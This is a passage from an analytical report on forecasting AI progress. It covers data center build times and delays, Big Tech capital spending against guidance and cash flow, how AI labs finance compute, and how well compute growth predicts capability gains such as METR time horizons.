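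Funded projects also run late. In New Jersey, a developer working for the cloud company Nebius planned to finish its first 50 MW in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that it took 10 or 11, because suppliers delivered late and the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer to install than the walls. Oracle told investors in June that it would begin delivering a New Mexico site for OpenAI in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects no power there until 2029, because the site depends on a gas pipeline that lacks approval. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives 2028 as the completion date for the whole site. These dates conflict, so the site's progress will test the forecasts.

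### Counting the failures

Reports of failed projects multiplied in the autumn. The most widely repeated figure is at least 47 large American projects delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026. 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, traces it to a Financial Times report of 18 October, which took it from a firm that tracks regulatory information. The causes included problems with power, permits and financing.

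Other counts are much higher. The research firm Data Center Watch found that at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, were delayed or canceled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the firm counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter. In *Data center cancellations double*, McLaren (2026) estimates that $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter.

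The totals of 120 projects in six months and 47 in more than nine months must measure different things. Neither gives a failure rate, which would require knowing how many projects could have failed and how far along each one was. A missing pipeline at a site with signed contracts can remove more than a gigawatt from next year's capacity, while refusing to rezone a site with no customer removes none.

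Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, cites a more useful kind of figure, a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity will open in the next two years. That forecast is consistent with SemiAnalysis's stable forecast if the planned capacity includes many announced projects that SemiAnalysis leaves out.

### Which stage of a project to watch

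The two sides of the dispute mostly disagreed about what counts as a 2026 project. Their evidence, together with Epoch AI's record, suggests how much a forecaster learns at each stage:

| Stage | What it suggests about the opening date |
|---|---|
| Announcement | Very little. Delivery can come more than four years after the land purchase, or never. |
| Land, power and permits | The project is probably real. SemiAnalysis looks for at least two of the three, and preferably all of them. |
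| Construction under way | Likely to open, but often months late. The middle one of Epoch AI's five forecasts was four months out. |
| Roof finished | Six to eight months to go at New Carlisle and Abilene, if the power is ready. |

Orders for transformers and switchgear are also good evidence, since this equipment requires a deposit and often takes more than a year to arrive. But looking at only one stage of a project can mislead a forecaster. The tents at Prometheus had roofs but no electricity, so anyone judging by the buildings alone would have expected them to open much sooner.

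Construction is also better evidence about a building than about who will use it. In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took it over. This barely changed the world's supply of compute, but a forecast that counted the expansion toward OpenAI's share would have been wrong.

### How slow is this variable?

A data center can be built much faster than a chip factory, which takes three to five years. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, but it did so inside a disused appliance factory in Memphis, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. The site then held 100,000 processors and had about a fifteenth of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 has now.

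Gigawatt sites take longer. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that reaching one gigawatt takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction. The lower figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, but the site took about 15 months from the first land clearing. New Carlisle took just over two years, and Abilene took about two years and five months if the November date is right. Satellite images therefore give one to two and a half years of warning for the largest sites, and less for smaller ones. Epoch AI mostly covers projects due within two or three years.

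Getting electricity is often the slowest part of building a data center. New grid connections take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for the most efficient gas turbines. Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site with converted jet engines, fuel cells or ship engines. This shortens the planned schedule but adds possible causes of delay. Crusoe, which built its own power plant at Abilene, finished the first two buildings in a record 12 months and then fell behind on the next ones. New Carlisle, which draws on the grid, reached a gigawatt before Abilene did.

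The size of the largest AI data center changes quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes two estimates from 2026, which show that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year. In the two years it takes to build a large site, the power record would grow about fivefold and the computing record about elevenfold. A forecaster can assume in November that a warm Pacific will still be warm in January, but cannot safely assume that today's largest data center will still be the largest in two years, though the rate of growth may persist.

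At these rates, a delay of a few months matters a lot in the short run. If every site opens four months late, the record for power on any given date is 24% lower than forecast, and the record for compute is 33% lower. The growth rate stays the same, though, so a change in that rate is a bigger risk to a five-year forecast than construction delays are.

Part of the growth in compute comes from better chips, which satellite images cannot show. The two doubling times imply that compute per watt at the record sites grows about 1.4-fold a year. The choice of chip also matters: Colossus 2 gets about 50% more compute per watt than New Carlisle. On 30 October 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. In the same revision it listed Meta as the owner of the chips, which it labels speculative, and changed its estimate to include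 an older type of chip in place of some of the newest ones.

The trend may be hard to beat. Extending Epoch AI's June trend line to 30 November 2026 gives a record of about 1.43 million H100-equivalents, within 3% of the current estimate for Colossus 2. A forecaster would have needed very accurate information about individual sites to do better, though one close match could be luck.

The known sites do suggest slower growth than the trend by 2028. Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2.26 GW of IT power in the second quarter of that year. If the record of 1.25 GW in November 2026 doubled every ten months, it would be about 4.2 GW by then. Fairwater's figure would mean doubling about every 20 months, and its date could slip further, since a year ago Epoch AI expected the site to be complete by September 2027.

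A company could still start a larger site in time. Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt about 15 months after land clearing began, but it started with an existing warehouse, and nobody has built 4 GW that fast. Growth in the largest single site therefore seems more likely than not to slow by mid-2028. Total compute could still keep growing, because companies can build more sites instead of bigger ones, but the total is harder to track in overhead images. Epoch AI estimates that the 99 sites in its database, which total 15.7 GW of IT power, hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

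## Spending plans: how far ahead AI compute budgets can be known

Companies commit money to chips and buildings before either exists, so their budgets might give earlier notice of future compute than satellite images do. The largest buyers publish a spending forecast, called guidance, around the start of each year and update it every quarter. In 2025 they spent 10% to 22% more than they first forecast, and in 2026 they raised their guidance again. By late October 2026, Amazon and Alphabet had said only that they would spend considerably more in 2027, and Meta had postponed its guidance for that year.

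### What a compute budget contains

Most AI compute begins as capital spending by a few cloud companies, which buy servers, network equipment and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, put about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking and the rest into data centers. About three-quarters of Microsoft's spending went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Microsoft's spending also reflected higher memory prices, which don't add compute. Some capital spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon's also pays for warehouses, robots and satellites, and its cloud unit accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the quarter.

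Cloud companies also sign contracts that run for years. Servers bought under these contracts count as capital spending when they arrive, but rent and electricity are running costs and may never appear in the capital budget.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic rents much of its compute from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta's lab get theirs from their parent companies. A forecaster who adds Anthropic's rental spending to the cloud companies' capital spending will therefore count some of the same chips twice.

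### Guidance against spending

The table compares each company's spending guidance from early in the year with what it spent, for 2025, or what it expected in October to spend, for 2026. Where a company gave a range, percentages are calculated from the midpoint.

| | Early 2025 guidance | Spent | Difference | Early 2026 guidance | October 2026 guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
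| Amazon | About $105bn | $128bn | +22% | $200bn | $220bn | +10% |
| Alphabet | About $75bn | $91.4bn | +22% | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | +11% |
| Meta | $60–65bn | $72.2bn | +16% | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | +12% |
| Microsoft | About $80bn | $88bn | +10% | None (outside estimate: $140bn or more) | $170bn | +21% |

Microsoft's figures are the hardest to compare. Its 2025 numbers cover the financial year that ended in June, and it gave the $80 billion figure halfway through that year. That figure was for AI data centers alone, while the $88 billion covers all capital spending. For 2026, the January estimate comes from Fitzgerald because Microsoft had given no figure for the calendar year.

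All the errors are in the same direction, but they are small compared with the growth in spending. Epoch AI found that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle had been growing by about 70% a year. At that rate, a 10% error equals about two months of growth, and a 22% error equals about four and a half months.

However, guidance was hardly better than the trend. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $292 billion in 2025. The trend of 70% growth would have taken that to $496 billion in 2026, while their guidance added up to $505 billion. They now expect to spend about $560 billion, so both forecasts were about 10% too low. Correcting for the previous year's bias would not have helped much. The three companies had spent 20% more than their 2025 guidance, and adding 20% to their 2026 guidance gives $607 billion, which is 8% too high.

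Companies' own guidance forecast AI capital spending better than Wall Street analysts did. The Next Web (2026) reports that the analysts' consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

The 2026 comparison is also incomplete, and two of the January forecasts may still be right. Meta had spent $86 billion by the end of September. To reach its current range, it needs to spend another $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $35 billion in the third. Alphabet needs to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $51 billion in the third. If both spend as much as they did in the third quarter, Meta will finish the year at $121 billion and Alphabet at $183 billion, within the ranges they gave at the start of the year.

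Sites that open late make such a shortfall more likely. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter after forecasting more than $50 billion. The company blamed other firms for delivering computing capacity late. Its forecast was about 10% too high only one quarter ahead, even though it had the money and wanted to spend it.

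Guidance given late in the year has been more accurate. In October 2025 Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion that year, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), and Meta expected $70–72 billion, according to Newsday. Both forecasts were within 3% of actual spending, but the companies had already spent most of the money by October.

### How much is already committed

Companies have now committed by contract to spend far more than their capital spending for a year. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together these equal more than five years of Alphabet's capital spending at the 2026 rate. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft added nearly $900 billion of AI-related commitments in the second quarter, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026).

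These totals show that the companies intend to keep buying, but are a poor guide to spending in any one year. The contracts run for different lengths of time, and they include electricity and rent as well as chips. Some also allow cancellation. Anthropic may be able to cancel its $45 billion agreement with the British cloud company Nscale if Nscale cannot finance a data center in West Virginia or delivers it late, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 정.

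Companies have cut budgets quickly before. In October 2022 Meta said it would spend $34–39 billion in 2023. Its share price fell sharply, it redesigned its data centers, and by February it had lowered the range to $30–33 billion. It spent about $28 billion, 23% below the middle of the original range. Meta has signed far larger contracts since then, so an equally deep cut within a few months would be harder now. But spending has risen every year since 2023, so nobody has seen how well these contracts would hold up in a downturn.

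Revenue can push budgets up just as fast. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, as quoted by the software company MindStudio. An 80-fold annual rate means tripling in one quarter, while the plan implied growth of about 1.8-fold. After three months, demand was therefore about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for.

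Budgets are therefore slow to fall below what companies have already contracted to spend, but spending above that level can change within a quarter or two.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

Until 2026 the largest cloud companies could pay for their data centers out of operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before any investment. In June 2026 Epoch AI forecast when the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow. It fitted growth curves to their quarterly accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capital spending by about 70%, and the two curves crossed around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow curve at different dates put the crossing between the second and fourth quarters.

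The forecast was about right. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion over the first nine months of 2026. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. The shift to a deficit may have come a quarter sooner than the central forecast, since Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates it to the second quarter. That is plausible, because the four companies other than Oracle had only $7 billion left between them in that quarter, and Oracle was already spending more than it took in.

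As with chip factories, Epoch AI's dates were less accurate for individual companies than for the total. Its trends implied that free cash flow would turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet's turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, three quarters early, and Meta's in the third quarter of 2026, a year early. Meta's shortfall was only $2.1 billion, and a European fine accounted for more than half of Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall in the third quarter. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion in free cash flow, and Epoch AI does not expect it to turn negative until 2028.

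A company does not have to stop spending when its free cash flow turns negative. Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion for the year to September, even though its operations brought in $168.3 billion, 29% more than in the year before. The five companies cut share buybacks by 83% to save cash. In the third quarter Alphabet raised about $41 billion by selling shares and borrowing, and in late October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first sale in dollars since 2017. Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

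The amounts could soon become much larger. At the pace of the first nine months, the five companies will spend about $740 billion in 2026 and take in about $725 billion. If both of Epoch AI's growth rates continued for another year, they would spend about $1.26 trillion in 2027 and take in about $890 billion, so they would need about $370 billion from elsewhere. Fitzgerald expects slower growth, with the four companies other than Oracle spending about $1 trillion. If spending by all five grew at that rate, the gap would be about $130 billion. Either way, spending in 2027 depends partly on lenders and shareholders, whose willingness to fund it can change in days. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on the day after its October results.

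### Who can still borrow

AI labs need outside money even more than cloud companies do. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), published on 12 August, examined how Anthropic's suppliers financed a $50 billion plan that the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt in two parts:

- Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A new company owns the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
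- Developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centers, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and operate for Anthropic.

Larger companies took on much of the risk. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, will cover losses up to a limit on $30 billion of the chip debt. Google provides similar support if Fluidstack stops paying its rent. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. Broadcom's support explains only part of the difference, because the supported lenders also get repaid first.

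Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for the leading labs. The unsupported $4.5 billion of chip debt is the best evidence for this, because those lenders were relying on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips, but it is only 13% of the total chip debt. Anthropic could also show later lenders that its revenue had grown exceptionally fast, to more than $47 billion annualized by May.

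Two months later, credit was tighter for some borrowers. 정 reports that shares in CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI data centers, fell 23.6% in one week in October, and that some corporate bonds traded at distressed prices. SB Energy and Firmus Grid, two companies in the same business, delayed or shelved plans to sell shares to the public. Some executives expected the number of smaller AI cloud companies to fall from hundreds to between seven and ten.

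This is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion, because the trouble was mostly among smaller companies without a wealthy guarantor, and Microsoft could still borrow $25 billion in the same month. But it weakens the case for extending that conclusion beyond the near term. Labs rely on some of those smaller companies for capacity, and Google, one of the guarantors, no longer covers its investment with cash from its operations. The rating agency S&P expects six large AI spenders, including Google's parent, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with a recovery perhaps by 2029, according to Yicai. If lenders begin to wait for results before funding each new expansion, as Edelman and Ho predicted, the delay would mainly affect sites due from 2028 onward, since many of those due in 2027 are already funded.

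### Why the total does not fix the next training run

Even a perfect forecast of the industry's total spending would not show each lab's share. Epoch AI estimates that much of the world's AI compute is held outside the leading labs, so OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total has grown. That can continue only until they hold most of it, after which their growth would depend on how fast the world makes chips.

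A lab then divides its compute between serving customers and research and development, which covers both experiments and the training of new models. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run gets only part of the first amount:

largest run = total compute × share for research and development × share of that for one run

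Even a forecaster who knows a lab's total spending exactly may not know how much will go to a single training run. Anthropic spent 60% of its 2025 total on research and development, but that share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70% in another year. If one run takes 10% to 30% of research and development spending, it uses 4% to 21% of the total. These ranges are only illustrative, but they give a fivefold uncertainty, equal to about three years of growth in spending at 70% a year.

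Labs can also quickly change how they divide compute between training models and running them, because many of the same chips can do both. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's new image generator attracted so many users that the company borrowed compute from research to keep up, CEO Sam Altman later said. Labs can use new capacity to serve customers directly, too. Anthropic used compute it rented from SpaceX in 2026 to raise usage limits for some subscribers to its coding tool, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter.

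Such shifts have practical limits. The largest training runs need many chips with fast connections between them, so a lab cannot simply combine spare chips from scattered sites. Contracts with customers may also require it to keep some capacity available.

Total spending matters more over longer periods, because the share that goes to one training run cannot exceed 100%. Five years of 70% annual growth would multiply spending 14-fold, while moving from the bottom to the top of the illustrative range of shares would enlarge a run only fivefold, and could happen only once. A budget forecast is therefore a poor guide to the size of a lab's next run, but a better guide to how large its runs could be in five years, if spending keeps growing at roughly the present rate.

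## How well compute predicts what AI can do

Knowing AI labs' future compute improves a forecast only if compute strongly affects what AI can do. More compute makes models more capable when nothing else changes, but better algorithms and training data have recently contributed at least as much. Compute data also would not have predicted the largest recent change in the pace of progress.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a success rate of 50%. In METR's data from March 2025, the time horizon doubled about every 7 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

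### What extra compute does on its own

Researchers isolate the effect of compute by comparing models trained with the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute. This is like fixing the ocean temperature in a weather model and studying the resulting weather.

The comparison needs a measure of ability that works for weak and strong models alike, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by fitting

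score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65.

Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

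C = k × ln(compute) + b

The term b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. k averaged 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39, a little more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Covering the whole distance with compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ran a similar test on the time horizon, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. They estimate that ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The direction of the effect is well established, but its size for today's largest models is less certain, because the gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models tested and many of the horizons were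 inferred from benchmark scores.

### A forecast of slower progress

Whitfill and colleagues then asked what would happen to the time horizon if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is now training compute, E is the compute a lab uses for experiments, and A measures how good the algorithms are. In the first equation, better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute. In the second, more experiments speed up the search for better algorithms, while β accounts for good ideas getting harder to find.

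After a while, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast as E, with all growth rates in logarithms. If labs also keep a constant ratio between training and experiments, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the slope from the test on model families, about 0.45. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

This result depends on the assumption that compute limits algorithmic progress and research labor, human or AI, does not. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out rapid AI self-improvement through better software alone. They also assume that γ stays constant as models grow.

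The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press in September 2025. In these projections, compute growth stays near its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the historical trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay relative to the trend is about seven years.

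Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If growth halves on some date, a milestone that was due one year after that date takes two years, and one that was due seven years after takes fourteen. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the leveling off among large models, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

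They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and the time horizon has since grown faster than the trend they started from. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027. That is before the projected slowdown in compute begins, so it could delay only later milestones.

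### How much comes from better algorithms

Most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

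Anthropic may not be typical, since it believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and one reply in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the company's strongest models may have used more compute.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. With compute held fixed, better algorithms would still raise capability by about 0.30 a year, slightly more than half of the frontier's total rise of 0.55. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing 4.4-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of four- to fivefold. But the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute (k) differed between the three Llama generations, so the estimate for algorithms could be anywhere from no progress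 to 50-fold a year.

Other estimates vary just as widely. Whitfill and colleagues' method gives 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold, but this is for the compute needed to match a capability that another model has already reached. Matching a capability can take less compute than reaching it first, because a developer can train a small model on a stronger one's output.

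Much of this progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, with efficiency less than doubling each year. This is well below the other estimates, partly because the tests were small and covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

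After pretraining, labs improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems correctly. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that, after pretraining, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text. Yet o3 scored far higher on capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3 at its high setting scores 0.74 above GPT-4o. Closing that gap by scaling up the older method would have taken about 80 times the compute.

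### Whether better algorithms need more compute

If labs need more compute to find better algorithms, compute matters more than its direct share of progress suggests. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, then grows 24-fold. If the growth of compute falls to twofold a year, which is half as fast in logarithms, the result depends on how algorithms respond:

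| | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Slowdown in logarithms | Time for five years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4× | 6× | 24× | — | 5 years |
| Algorithms independent of compute | 2× | 6× | 12× | 22% | 6.4 years |
| Algorithms scale with compute | 2× | 2.4× | 4.9× | 50% | 10 years |

Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so when growth in effective compute slows, capability growth slows by the same percentage. The speed of algorithmic progress matters less here than whether it depends on compute. If algorithms improved independently of compute, the slowdown would be 33% with twofold improvement a year and 13% with 50-fold improvement. If algorithmic progress scales with compute, the slowdown is 50% however fast algorithms improve.

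Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most recent gains. One reason is that labs have to test ideas at full size. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has observed that many improvements look good in small models but fail in large ones.

Some improvements also help more as compute grows. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that two improvements of this kind account for 91% of the efficiency gains in that research. However, the 91% is an extrapolation from small experiments to models about 100,000 times as large.

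Other evidence suggests that algorithms depend less on compute. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that labs probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training compute grows little in that time, so most of the measured progress should be real improvement rather than a side effect of scale.

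Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which a growing number of researchers contributes to progress. In that version, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But the values they used imply that algorithms improve only about twofold a year when compute grows fourfold. If algorithms actually improve sixfold a year, and the progress beyond twofold does not depend on compute, the slowdown is about 29%. A slowdown of 30% to 45% seems a reasonable guess for now, although nobody has measured it directly.

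### The trend as the baseline

In 2023, a forecaster who knew nothing about chip production could have extended past progress and predicted that the models of 2025 would be much better. Compute therefore adds skill to a forecast only if it helps predict when progress will depart from that trend.

Whitfill and colleagues observe that compute and the time horizon both grew at nearly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Two quantities that grow steadily are almost perfectly correlated, whether or not one causes the other, so the historical record provides little evidence about whether faster growth in compute leads to faster progress. To test this, researchers would need periods when the growth of compute changed noticeably, and there have been few.

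Suppose average annual growth over the next few years is uncertain, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.3 for compute and a factor of 2 for algorithms. A perfect forecast of compute would then explain 13% of the variation around the trend (a correlation of 0.35) if algorithmic progress is independent of compute, or 43% (a correlation of 0.66) if it scales with compute. By comparison, El Niño has a correlation of at most about 0.58 with winter rain in southern California.

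Real forecasts would do worse because outsiders do not know future compute exactly. Labs usually keep their training compute secret, and they can move compute between research and serving customers.

### Would compute data have predicted the faster doubling?

Given Whitfill and colleagues' slope, the faster doubling would have required effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the slower one. The horizon grows tenfold a year if it doubles every 3.6 months, and 3.3-fold if it doubles every 7 months.

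If algorithms had kept improving at the same rate, compute would have had to grow almost 50-fold a year instead of fourfold. If algorithmic progress scaled with compute, compute would still have had to grow about 15-fold a year. None of the available data show growth close to either rate. The computing capacity of the largest data center grew 3.3-fold a year, and capital spending by the biggest cloud companies grew about 70% a year. The calculation assumes that the slope from the Llama and Qwen models still holds, but the gap is too large for a modest error to explain.

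Recent models gave a much better clue to the pace of progress. The 7-month doubling time covers the whole period since 2019, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found the same long-run rate. But METR's first report had already mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, notes that this faster estimate rested on only six data points.

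Ho and colleagues found a similar break in their own data, where capability rose 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterward. Their formula for converting capability into time horizon gives doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months for these rates. Most of the apparent change between March 2025 and November 2026 therefore happened before March 2025. Ho and colleagues attribute the faster progress largely to reasoning models, which were trained with a new method.

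The best time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Extending that figure for 20 months gives these forecasts:

| | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 32 hours |
| Measured | Up to 27 hours |

The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks, but it suggests that a forecaster would have done well to trust the recent trend over the long-run one. Whitfill and colleagues' model would not have helped forecast 2026, because compute was not projected to depart from its trend until 2028.

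Some compute-based reasoning has been wrong so far. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though it could still come in 2027. The prediction depends on how labs divide their compute, which is much harder for outsiders to observe than a data center.

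Progress in pretraining also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the prediction errors of OpenAI's models have fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the years before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the test data are limited and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the error curve is a measurement artifact.

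One explanation, from the LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, gw argues, it could apply two years of research at once and use compute that had been sitting unused. If that is right, the unused compute acted somewhat like the heat stored below the surface of the Pacific. A forecaster could have seen that a jump was possible, but not when OpenAI would fix its training problems.

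A sudden increase in compute can also look like a lasting acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests such an increase as one possible reason for an unusually strong result from Anthropic, whose Mythos model appeared to be about five times as large as its predecessor. By Ho and colleagues' formula, five times the training compute adds about half a year of normal progress, but a company cannot repeat such a jump every few months.

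### Disagreement over the straight line

METR's time horizons fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope changes little when the method changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the slope while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

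The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, a difference of about four months of progress at the current rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also bias the slope.

Other critics doubt that the line describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half, and the trend would still be useful. But Naam finds the gap is growing, which would mean that practical ability is improving more slowly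 than the line suggests.

METR's own update supports part of this criticism. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress stayed exponential on tasks with checkable answers, while models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so it may have sped up progress on checkable tasks and widened the gap between them and tasks that require judgment.

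In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project expect AI to speed up AI research and push progress ahead of any straight line. They think it likely that in 2027 a company would rather keep the AIs that do its research than the best team of human researchers.

Naam and the AI Futures Project could both be right if AI research consists mostly of checkable tasks. Extending the recent trend has been the most accurate way to forecast AI progress on such tasks one or two years ahead, but the record for judgment-heavy work is still too short to extend.

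### How AI differs from weather

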